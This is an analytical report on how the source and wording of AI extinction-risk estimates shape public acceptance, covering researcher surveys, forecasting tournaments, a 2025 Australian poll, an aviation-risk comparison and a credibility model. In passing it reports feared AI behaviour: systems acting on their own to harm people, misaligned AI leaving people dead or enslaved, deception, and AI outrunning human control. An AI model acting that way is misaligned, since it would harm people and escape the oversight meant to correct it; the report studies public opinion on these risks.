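# How the source and framing of AI risk estimates affect what the public will accept

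## What it means to call an AI risk acceptable, and where the estimates come from

In survey research, an acceptable risk is the level of risk a person says they would tolerate, given what they have heard about the benefits and the alternatives. For artificial intelligence (AI), the harms range from fraud and lost jobs to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. There are no past cases from which to calculate how often AI leads to existential catastrophe, so the public has to rely on estimates, which may come from a famous scientist, a group of forecasters, or an employee of the company building the system. When people say how much AI risk they would accept, their answers may reflect the risk itself, who estimated it, or how the question described it.

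Source attribution means telling respondents who made an estimate. A source effect is a change in their answers caused by the attribution when the number and wording stay the same. A framing effect is a change caused by describing the same risk differently. Both terms are informative only when it is clear which answer changed.

### Four questions that look like one

Pollsters ask people at least four things about AI risk: how likely they think a harm is (perceived likelihood), how worried they are, how much risk they would accept, and which policy they support. The most exact form of the acceptance question measures a person's tolerance threshold, the highest probability of a stated harm that they would still accept.

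Survey results from autumn 2026 show how easily perceived likelihood, worry and policy preferences blur into a single story about public alarm. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a US poll in which about two-thirds of respondents warned of moderate risk, which is a perceived likelihood. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a worry, that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and a policy preference, for slowing development rather than ending it. Most Americans held the worry. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) also reported a policy preference, with more than half of surveyed AI researchers in favour of slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. None of these results is a tolerance threshold, but members of the public were asked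 about acceptable risk in a 2025 Australian survey.

A hypothetical survey respondent thinks there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100. She is not very worried, since 2100 is a long way off and she has more immediate problems. The highest chance she would accept is one in a million, because she can think of no benefit worth everybody's life. But she doesn't want her government to halt AI development, because she expects other countries to carry on regardless. Her answers are consistent, yet a pollster who asked only about worry would classify her as relaxed, and one who asked only about policy would conclude that she is content with the risk. Both would miss that she believes the risk is ten thousand times the level she would accept.

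Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His estimate of the likelihood is separate from his judgment about whether anyone should accept it, so someone else could agree with the estimate but disagree that the risk is too high to accept.

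The best-known public statement on AI risk gives no probability. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a poll of 1,001 US voters that July in which 70% agreed with the statement. A person can agree with it whether they think the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.

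### What a survey experiment is

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a text or question and compare the answers. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics, prior fear of AI and even traits nobody measured, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the versions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used this method on 111 AI experts. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of fears about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

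Kestin and Soares ran a similar but weaker study. They polled an audience at Harvard before and after a talk in which Soares, who runs an institute that warns of AI catastrophe, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median perceived likelihood of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Because everyone heard the same talk and there was no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments, the speaker, or a wish to agree with the rest of the audience. Kestin and Soares raise the last possibility themselves.

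### Who has published an estimate

Individual scientists' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at effectively zero. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave "maybe 20 percent" as the chance that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. This more recent estimate covers a much broader outcome than extinction. A survey could truthfully introduce Christiano as either an AI researcher or a company insider, so the categories overlap.

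The most widely circulated figure for AI scientists as a group is now old. It comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One version of the question, reproduced by Kestin and Soares, asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 respondents to that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. When the question set a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, the figure cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Depending on the version, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, a range repeated in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The same survey can therefore be accurately cited for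 "5%", "16%" or "up to half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance".

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that asking researchers for a probability assumes they have special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024, the team instead asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. In the full sample of 4,260, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a separate survey of the UK public.

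This is good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about first, but poor evidence that they think it improbable. A researcher can name misinformation as the top worry and still put extinction at 5%, so the London result is consistent with the 2023 median. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorts the answers into categories and adds that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Only 7.6% of the people invited took part, and the fieldwork is more than two years old.

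When Field asked more directly about scepticism, 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. The shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is blunter and calls it irresponsible to predict that human-level AI will soon kill everyone, though he offers no probability (Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Anyone who begins a survey text with "scientists estimate" has therefore chosen some scientists over others.

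Forecasting groups base their authority on their track records. Superforecasters, for example, are chosen for outstanding results in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven sceptics of AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and revising their estimates. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned experts' median fell from 25% to 20%. The medians were still more than a hundredfold apart, although each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

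The institute defined the catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, leaves fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy. A future in which AI runs everything while billions of people live comfortably would not count, though it might well count as "disempowerment" in the 2023 survey. When the institute asked the same people about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including very low human well-being, most of the gap between the groups disappeared. The medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Thinking the catastrophe unlikely did not make all the sceptics tolerant of the risk, and one remarked that their side considered even 1% high.

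The largest recent expert panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025, covering 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carry on as they are. They gave the highest figure, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, affordable precautions in place, they expected only five risks to stay above 10%.

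"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of something intangible such as democratic norms, so a financial disaster that killed nobody would qualify. Saeri and colleagues describe their 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. The project's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls a 10% chance over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. That judgment comes from regulatory practice, not from the experts who estimated the likelihood, and it doesn't measure what the public would tolerate.

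Company staff have only recently become a prominent source of risk estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, was among those who issued warnings in September 2026. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Other insiders warn without giving a number. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warn of "a real risk" that AI development outruns human control and ask the US government to help develop ways of slowing it.

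| Kind of source | Estimate | Date | Event | Time horizon and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named individual: Christiano (Wilkins) | About 20% | November 2026 | People dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally because of misaligned AI | One year |
| Named individuals: Yampolskiy and LeCun (Field) | 99% and effectively zero | Cited in 2025 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None given |
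| Survey of AI scientists: Grace and colleagues (Kestin and Soares) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 2023 (history) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None in this version |
| Survey of AI scientists: O’Donovan and colleagues | No probability; 3.4% name existential risk as their top worry | June–July 2024 (history) | Whatever worries the researcher most | None |
| Forecasting group: Forecasting Research Institute | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned experts 20% (medians) | April–May 2023 (history) | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | By 2100 |
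| Expert panel: Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Five years, no new precautions |
| Company staff: Hubinger (VandeHei and Allen) | Above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Company staff: *Pacing the Frontier* | None | July 2026 | AI development outruns human understanding or control | None |

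The percentages in the table can't be compared directly because they cover different periods and outcomes. Christiano's 20% is for one year, while Hubinger's 10% is for ten. If Hubinger's risk is the same every year, it comes to 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1% a year, so Christiano's figure is about nineteen times as high. His estimate also covers many outcomes that Hubinger's leaves out. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is higher than the 2023 researchers' median of 5%, but this doesn't show that the panel was more pessimistic about extinction, because it gave no estimate for extinction.

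Suppose a pollster randomly assigns half the respondents to read Hubinger's warning and the other half to read the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%, and finds that Hubinger's readers will accept less AI risk. They may trust an insider more than a forecaster. But they could equally be responding to the larger number (10% is more than eighty times 0.12%), the date that feels closer (ten years rather than 2100), or the plainer wording ("kills all humans" rather than a definition with a clause about world output). Random assignment makes the two groups of people similar, but the messages still differ in all these ways, so the pollster can't tell whether the source made the difference. Field's four readings have the same limitation, since they differ in author, argument and vividness.

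To isolate the effect of a source, researchers have to keep the wording, number, event and time horizon of an estimate the same and change only the name attached to it. Matching the number alone is not enough. Hubinger and Nanda both work at AI companies and both put the chance of human extinction at about 10%, but Hubinger gave a deadline, and Nanda's figure appears in The Jerusalem Post's summary without one. Real sources almost never agree on all these details, so most of the names in such an experiment would belong to people who never gave that estimate.

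## The 2025 Australian survey of acceptable AI risk

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), run by researchers at the University of Queensland, comes closer than most polls to asking people how much AI risk they would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of the 933 Australians in the 2025 survey expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He compares that expectation with forecasts of AI catastrophe and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. The two comparisons use the same survey answers and differ only in the source of the forecast.

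### No sign of a source experiment

Noetel does not say that the SARA researchers attributed the same estimate to different sources, which would have tested source effects directly. He gives each result as a single figure for the whole sample, whereas researchers who randomly assign different versions normally report a figure for each. He also names no source for the percentages in the questions. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats his headline figures and cites a technical report compiled on 26 November 2025. Neither summary gives the exact question wording, recruitment method, weighting or margins of error. The technical report could still contain a comparison that both summaries leave out, but the publicised results do not provide evidence of a source effect on acceptance, perceived likelihood, worry or policy support.

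The exact wording would matter even without an experiment. Respondents have to trust someone to accept "experts estimate a 5% risk", but they only have to imagine the risk if the question says "suppose the risk were 5%". It is unclear from the summaries which kind of question people answered.

More detail is available about the team's 2024 survey. The researchers recruited 1,141 adults through an online panel in January and February, set quotas for gender, age and state, and used census data to adjust the results to the adult population. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reported that four in five respondents considered preventing AI catastrophe a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. About one in three thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Yet four in ten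 supported AI development, while three in ten opposed it. Unlike some of the 2025 questions, these did not ask respondents to consider giving anything up.

If the 933 people surveyed in 2025 were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about ±1.5 percentage points for a result of 94% and about ±3 points for a result of 50%. If they were recruited through a panel, as in 2024, the uncertainty would be greater.

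### What respondents would give up for safety

In the survey, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The researchers supplied both figures as assumptions, so someone who believes the risk is one in a million can still answer yes. A yes also doesn't mean that the respondent finds a 0.5% risk acceptable, only that they prefer it after a ten-year delay to a 5% risk without the delay.

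According to Noetel, a majority would back even a 50-year delay, though he doesn't give the exact share. Most people over 40 would not live another 50 years, so any of them who said yes were giving up whatever AI might have done for them.

The question about benefits is the closest SARA comes to measuring a tolerance threshold. Half the respondents would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Their threshold for that bargain could be anywhere from zero to just under 1%, and a single question can't narrow it further. Noetel doesn't say how many of the other half would take the bargain and how many were unsure.

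The trade looks good from a purely selfish point of view. Someone with 40 years left who accepts a 1% chance of immediate death loses 0.4 years on average and gains 20. Yet half the sample rejected it. Perhaps they were thinking of their children, doubted that the benefits would arrive, or objected to anyone risking other people's lives. They don't seem to have been weighing average years gained against average years lost, which is a problem for the 4,000-fold figure because it is the same kind of average.

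Only 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure AI safety. Asked what stops people using AI, 32% chose distrust of the companies making it, second only to privacy at 57%. Nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. These results don't show how Australians would react to a risk estimate from a company. They may doubt that a company will keep its product safe but still believe its warning that the product is dangerous, because the warning could cost the company money.

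When asked to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much, while 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. But these questions offered no middle option, and many Australians choose one when they can. Minderoo Foundation's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* reports a poll in which 36% chose strict rules for AI when the alternatives were balanced or minimal ones, and 53% chose balanced. When the same poll offered only two options, support for strict regulation was 69%. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) dates the fieldwork to 20–28 January 2026, so a shift in public opinion cannot explain the 33-point gap. The gap was 36 points in the previous round, in August 2025. SARA's 74% may also include many people who would have chosen something milder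 if they could.

In a later poll, conducted in November by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, 65% of Australians said the potential risks of AI to society outweigh the benefits, up from 52% in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). The article also cites a Pew survey of more than 30 countries that found Australians among the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. SARA's percentages might therefore be lower in other countries.

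### Where the 4,000 and the 30,000 come from

Noetel doesn't set out his calculation, but the inputs he gives include about 150 aviation deaths a year and forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. Those forecasts match the results of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction. The AI specialists' medians were 12% and 3%.

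Suppose that extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive and that any lesser catastrophe would kill exactly a tenth of them. Let E be the chance of extinction and C the chance of a catastrophe of any size, extinction included. With 75 years to go until 2100:

Expected deaths per year = 8 billion × [E + 0.1 × (C − E)] ÷ 75

For the superforecasters, the part in square brackets is 0.38% + 0.1 × 1.75%, or 0.555%. That gives about 44 million expected deaths, or 592,000 a year, roughly 3,900 times the 150 from aviation. For the AI specialists, it is 3% + 0.1 × 9%, or 3.9%, which gives 4.2 million expected deaths a year, about 28,000 times the aviation figure. Adding the two risks without accounting for the fact that C already includes E would give multiples of 4,200 and 29,900. Either way, the results round to Noetel's 4,000 and 30,000.

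His opening image supports this reconstruction. He asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day, and 592,000 deaths a year is about 1,600 a day, or about 320 per aircraft. He calls this the level of risk that Australians currently face, but the crashes in the calculation are worldwide. Australia has about 28 million people, so its share by population would be one crash every seven or eight weeks. The multiple stays the same, because the 150 aviation deaths are also a worldwide figure, but the image becomes much less frightening.

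Changing only the forecasters multiplies the result by seven. Noetel attributes the whole range from 2% to 12% to people with proven records in prediction tournaments. In the 2022 tournament, though, the 12% came from AI specialists, whom the organisers had recruited for their knowledge of the field. A reader who is persuaded by track records therefore has a reason to believe the 4,000 but not the 30,000.

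Other estimates from the previous section give a much wider range. The table below uses the same method and treats every existential catastrophe as the death of everyone alive, which is too pessimistic for outcomes people could survive, such as permanent disempowerment. It also assumes that the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had 2100 in mind, although this version of their question set no date.

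| Who made the forecast | Chance of the outcome | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation's 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | 0.12%, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 128,000 | 850 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13%, catastrophe by 2100 (0.38% extinction) | 592,000 | 3,900 |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | 12%, catastrophe by 2100 (3% extinction) | 4.2 million | 28,000 |
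| AI researchers, 2023, median (Kestin and Soares) | 5%, extinction or disempowerment | 5.3 million | 36,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean (Kestin and Soares) | 16.2%, extinction or disempowerment | 17.3 million | 115,000 |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | 10%, extinction within ten years | 80 million | 530,000 |

Hubinger's multiple is the largest partly because his deadline spreads the risk over ten years instead of 75. But a higher probability doesn't always mean a higher multiple. Saeri and colleagues report a higher probability than any in the table, 21.5% over five years, but they set a much lower threshold for a catastrophe. If every catastrophe in their study killed exactly a million people, the expected toll would be 43,000 deaths a year, less than 300 times aviation's. "Experts" is a loose label for this panel too. Among members who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities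 and only 4% at the companies building the most advanced AI.

The method also spreads the risk evenly over the rest of the century, whereas the forecasters placed most of it later in the century. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance of extinction. Over those eight years, the same formula gives about 11,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly 70 times aviation's. By these forecasts, the risk Australians "currently" face was much closer to that figure than to 4,000 times aviation's.

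The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. Faster progress could raise the estimates. In a follow-up question, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they supposed that AI as capable as humans, or AI with a comparable effect on the world, would arrive by 2070. At 1%, extinction alone gives a multiple of about 7,000.

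### Units of risk, and what "as safe as flying" means

The multiple between AI risk and aviation risk depends on the unit used for aviation risk. Noetel's two figures for flying agree, since 150 deaths a year at 1 in 30 million per flight implies 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year. But dividing worldwide AI deaths by worldwide aviation deaths averages the risk of flying over everyone on Earth, including people who never fly. A passenger might prefer to compare her own risks. On the superforecasters' figures, her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is 0.555% by 2100, or about 1 in 13,500 a year. That is about 2,200 times her yearly risk of dying in a crash if she takes one flight a year, and about 220 times if she takes ten. Mistakenly dividing her AI risk for the whole century by the risk of a single flight would give more than 160,000.

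Regulators use yet another measure, the risk per hour of operation. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US aviation guidance from 1988 limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI system running continuously until 2100 would run for about 657,000 hours. At that rate, its chance of such a failure would be about 0.066%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is only about six times as high. This is little reassurance, because a failed aircraft kills hundreds of people while extinction kills everyone. Still, an advocate could truthfully present either figure, the 4,000 or the six, as a comparison of AI with aviation safety.

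According to the same source, the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. If AI counted as a single plant, the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 13,500 a year would fall just within that limit, while the AI specialists' estimate of about 1 in 1,900 would be about five times the limit. Neither comparison is a serious proposal for regulating AI, since the nuclear limit was not written for human extinction, but they show that an estimate can exceed one limit 4,000-fold and still meet another.

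Respondents probably didn't have any of these numbers in mind. Few people know the risk of dying on a flight, and "as safe as commercial aviation" may simply have meant "very safe". It may also have meant inspections, licences and crash investigations, which are what safety *standards* usually consist of. Most people are also not used to thinking about very small probabilities. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, changing the question moved the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

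Respondents may not have been thinking about mass death either. In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan asked Australians who believed AI creates more problems than it solves why they thought so. The most common reasons were the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%) and inaccurate output (19%). Someone who wants a chatbot to be as dependable as an airliner could sincerely give the same answer as SARA's 94% without having any view about human extinction.

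SARA's benefit question is the best evidence against treating the 94% as a probability. If the 1% risk in that question is spread over the years to 2100, the formula gives about 700 times aviation's deaths for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and about 7,000 times for extinction. Half the sample did not reject that risk when it came with large benefits. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not reject a risk hundreds or thousands of times higher. These answers are not necessarily inconsistent, because the question about flying, as Noetel describes it, did not offer any benefits in return for the risk.

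### The case for comparing AI with aviation

Noetel argues that AI should have its own rules, as aviation, nuclear power and medicines do. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, has said that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, because badly designed rules could slow innovation. Noetel replies that distrust is already slowing the adoption of AI, and that people will use it more once it is trustworthy. Whether the multiple is 4,000 or 30,000 makes little difference to his argument, and he says himself that even the lowest risk estimates are far above what the public will tolerate.

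The arithmetic supports him on this point. For AI to match aviation's 150 deaths a year, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 700,000. Even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% is about 850 times that. Anyone who judges AI by worldwide deaths must therefore conclude that it falls far short of aviation's standard, unless they think the risk is practically zero, as Yann LeCun does. The calculation may even understate the public's objection, because it treats a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths as equal to 80 million certain deaths, and many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse.

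There is also no ready-made AI standard to use instead. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. Some uses, such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, have neither a social consensus nor an accident record from which to derive a rate. The proposal calls for structured public deliberation to set the rates, whereas aviation's one-in-a-billion standard came from a consensus of experts. Survey respondents who say they want airline-level safety are therefore endorsing the reputation of a standard that the public had no part in choosing.

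Noetel could make his point more reliably with the benefit question, which asks about acceptance and states a probability. Half of his respondents refused a 1% chance of catastrophe, even in exchange for large benefits. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance at 2.13% and its AI specialists at 12%. If respondents and forecasters had roughly the same kind of catastrophe and the same period in mind, the forecast risk is at least two to twelve times what that half of the public would accept.

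## How a source can change the answer: belief or tolerance

Noetel compares the risk that forecasters expect with the risk that the public will accept, and treats these as separate quantities. A survey that names the forecaster may mix the two, because the name can change respondents' answers in two ways. Respondents may trust the source enough to revise how likely they think the harm is, while still tolerating the same level of risk. The name may also change how much risk they will tolerate. A figure from an AI company, for example, may remind them who manages the danger and who profits from it, or that nobody asked for their consent.

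A change in belief and a change in tolerance can lead to the same refusal, but they call for different responses. If better evidence lowered the estimate from 10% to 3%, someone who refused because she believed the higher figure might change her mind, while someone who refused because she resents the company may not care.

### A simple model

Suppose a respondent blends her prior estimate with the one in the survey. She gives the source a weight, w, between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (she adopts its figure). The model blends the two estimates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 2% is 1 to 49.

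Believed log-odds = w × stated log-odds + (1 − w) × prior log-odds

She accepts the risk if the resulting probability is below her threshold. Suppose her prior is 2% (log-odds of −3.89), the survey's estimate is 10% (−2.20) and her threshold is 5%. If she gives the survey a weight of 0.8, her believed log-odds are −2.54, or about 7.3%, and she refuses. If she gives it a weight of 0.3, they are −3.38, or about 3.3%, and she accepts. She refuses whenever the weight is above about 0.56.

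Averaging the percentages directly works badly for small risks, though it is simpler than averaging log-odds. If someone starts at one in a million and gives a weight of 0.3 to a 10% estimate from a person she barely trusts, averaging the percentages moves her to 3%, a 30,000-fold increase. Averaging the log-odds moves her to about 1 in 31,000.

In the threshold route, the weight stays at 0.3, so she still believes the risk is 3.3%. Suppose she accepts a risk whenever the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. Her threshold is then B ÷ (B + L), where B is the value she puts on the benefits and L is the loss in a catastrophe. A threshold of 5% means she counts the catastrophe as 19 times as bad as the benefits are good. Now she learns that the estimate came from an AI company, and she thinks people like her may see only half of those benefits. Her threshold falls to 0.5 ÷ 19.5, or about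 2.6%, which is below the 3.3% she believes, so she refuses. Anger at the company could lower her threshold further, though this formula has no term for anger.

| What the name changes | Weight on the source | Believed probability | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 0.3 | 3.3% | 5% | Accepts |
| Belief | 0.8 | 7.3% | 5% | Refuses |
| Threshold | 0.3 | 3.3% | 2.6% | Refuses |

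The belief and tolerance routes can have different effects when the estimate is reassuring. Someone who starts at 20%, hears the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% and weights the two equally in log-odds ends up at about 1.7%. On the belief route, then, trust in a source makes people more accepting when its estimate is lower than their own. On the tolerance route, resentment of a source should make them less accepting whatever the estimate is.

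Under this model, a survey could also miss a source effect. If a respondent accepts a risk of at most one in a million, and a famous name raises her estimate of the risk from 2% to 10%, she would refuse at either figure, so a yes-or-no question about acceptance would record no change.

### How far a trusted source moves belief

Most of the evidence on the belief route comes from subjects other than AI. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students four short articles on current controversies and varied the source named at the end of each. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy five days earlier, and others to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated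 trustworthy.

Hovland and Weiss's main analysis covered 244 readings by 61 students. Students moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of readings with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one (those who moved towards it minus those who moved away). They learned the facts about equally well in both cases, so distrust seems to have stopped them from accepting the argument rather than from learning it.

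The size of the effect depended heavily on the topic. For the submarine, the figures were 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one. For the future of cinemas, the distrusted source, a gossip columnist, was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine. The question closest to acceptable risk was whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription. On that question, the trusted source produced a net seven changes among 31 students, and the distrusted source produced four among 30. These numbers are far too small to show that the source affected tolerance.

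Every article in the experiment had a named source, so the gap could mean that trusted sources made the articles more persuasive, that distrusted sources made them less persuasive, or both. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. A similar AI survey would need a group that sees the estimate with no source. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a scientist's name had made the warning more persuasive or a company's name had made it less so.

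Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, closing the gap and leaving net shifts of about 12% and 14%, respectively. The students had apparently stopped connecting the arguments with the people who made them. A survey that asks for an answer immediately after naming the source therefore measures the effect near its peak. But Hovland and Weiss did not expect the effect to fade when people link a speaker so closely with a position that they recall the two together, which could well be true of the best-known AI pessimists.

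More recent experiments have tested the authority of scientists as a group. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading once that scientists agree raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. Compared with people who hadn't read the message, the average reader would be at about the 71st percentile for perceived agreement and about the 55th for personal belief.

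The effect is even smaller for worry and policy support. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations and climate beliefs by 0.06 to 0.10. Worry rose by 0.05, but the margin of error included zero. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. The participants came from convenience samples and about two-thirds had degrees, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for whole populations.

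Supporters of consensus messages reply that the influence on policy is indirect. They say that people first correct their view of what scientists think, then shift their own beliefs and worries a little, and that these predict support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) takes this view and concludes that highlighting the consensus increases support. An effect that passes through several small steps would be hard to detect in a single experiment, so the two results can both be right, though neither concerns how much risk people would accept.

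In one of the climate results, the messages worked better on people who had less trust in climate scientists. The log-odds model can explain this, because a person's movement equals the weight they give the message multiplied by the distance between their prior and the stated figure. People who distrust climate scientists tend to start further from 97%, so they can move further even if they give the message less weight. An AI survey that compared only how far people moved could mistake the respondents who started furthest from the stated figure for the most trusting.

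AI researchers also have no equivalent of the 97% consensus among climate scientists. A truthful message about their views would have to report disagreement, which seems to be the kind of uncertainty that most damages credibility. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) examined 48 experiments and found that most of the harm to credibility came from portrayals of experts disagreeing. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that disagreement lowered credibility by a modest 0.12 standard deviations. When scientists instead admitted the limits of their own knowledge, their credibility rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations.

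A source who gives a range loses very little trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) told 1,122 participants that an official report gave a particular figure for UK unemployment (1,484,000), tigers in India or global warming. Some participants also saw a minimum and a maximum. Others read only that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague wording. The difference between the first two was too small to rule out chance. The vague wording also lowered trust in the report's writers, but that result did not recur in the second experiment.

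Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not change trust in its source. A meta-analysis of 28 studies by Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, also found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies had null results. Most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator, so they are limited evidence about a famous scientist or an AI company. Unemployment and tiger numbers are also facts about the present that somebody could check, whereas AI catastrophe is a question about the future, and people tend to dislike uncertainty about the future more.

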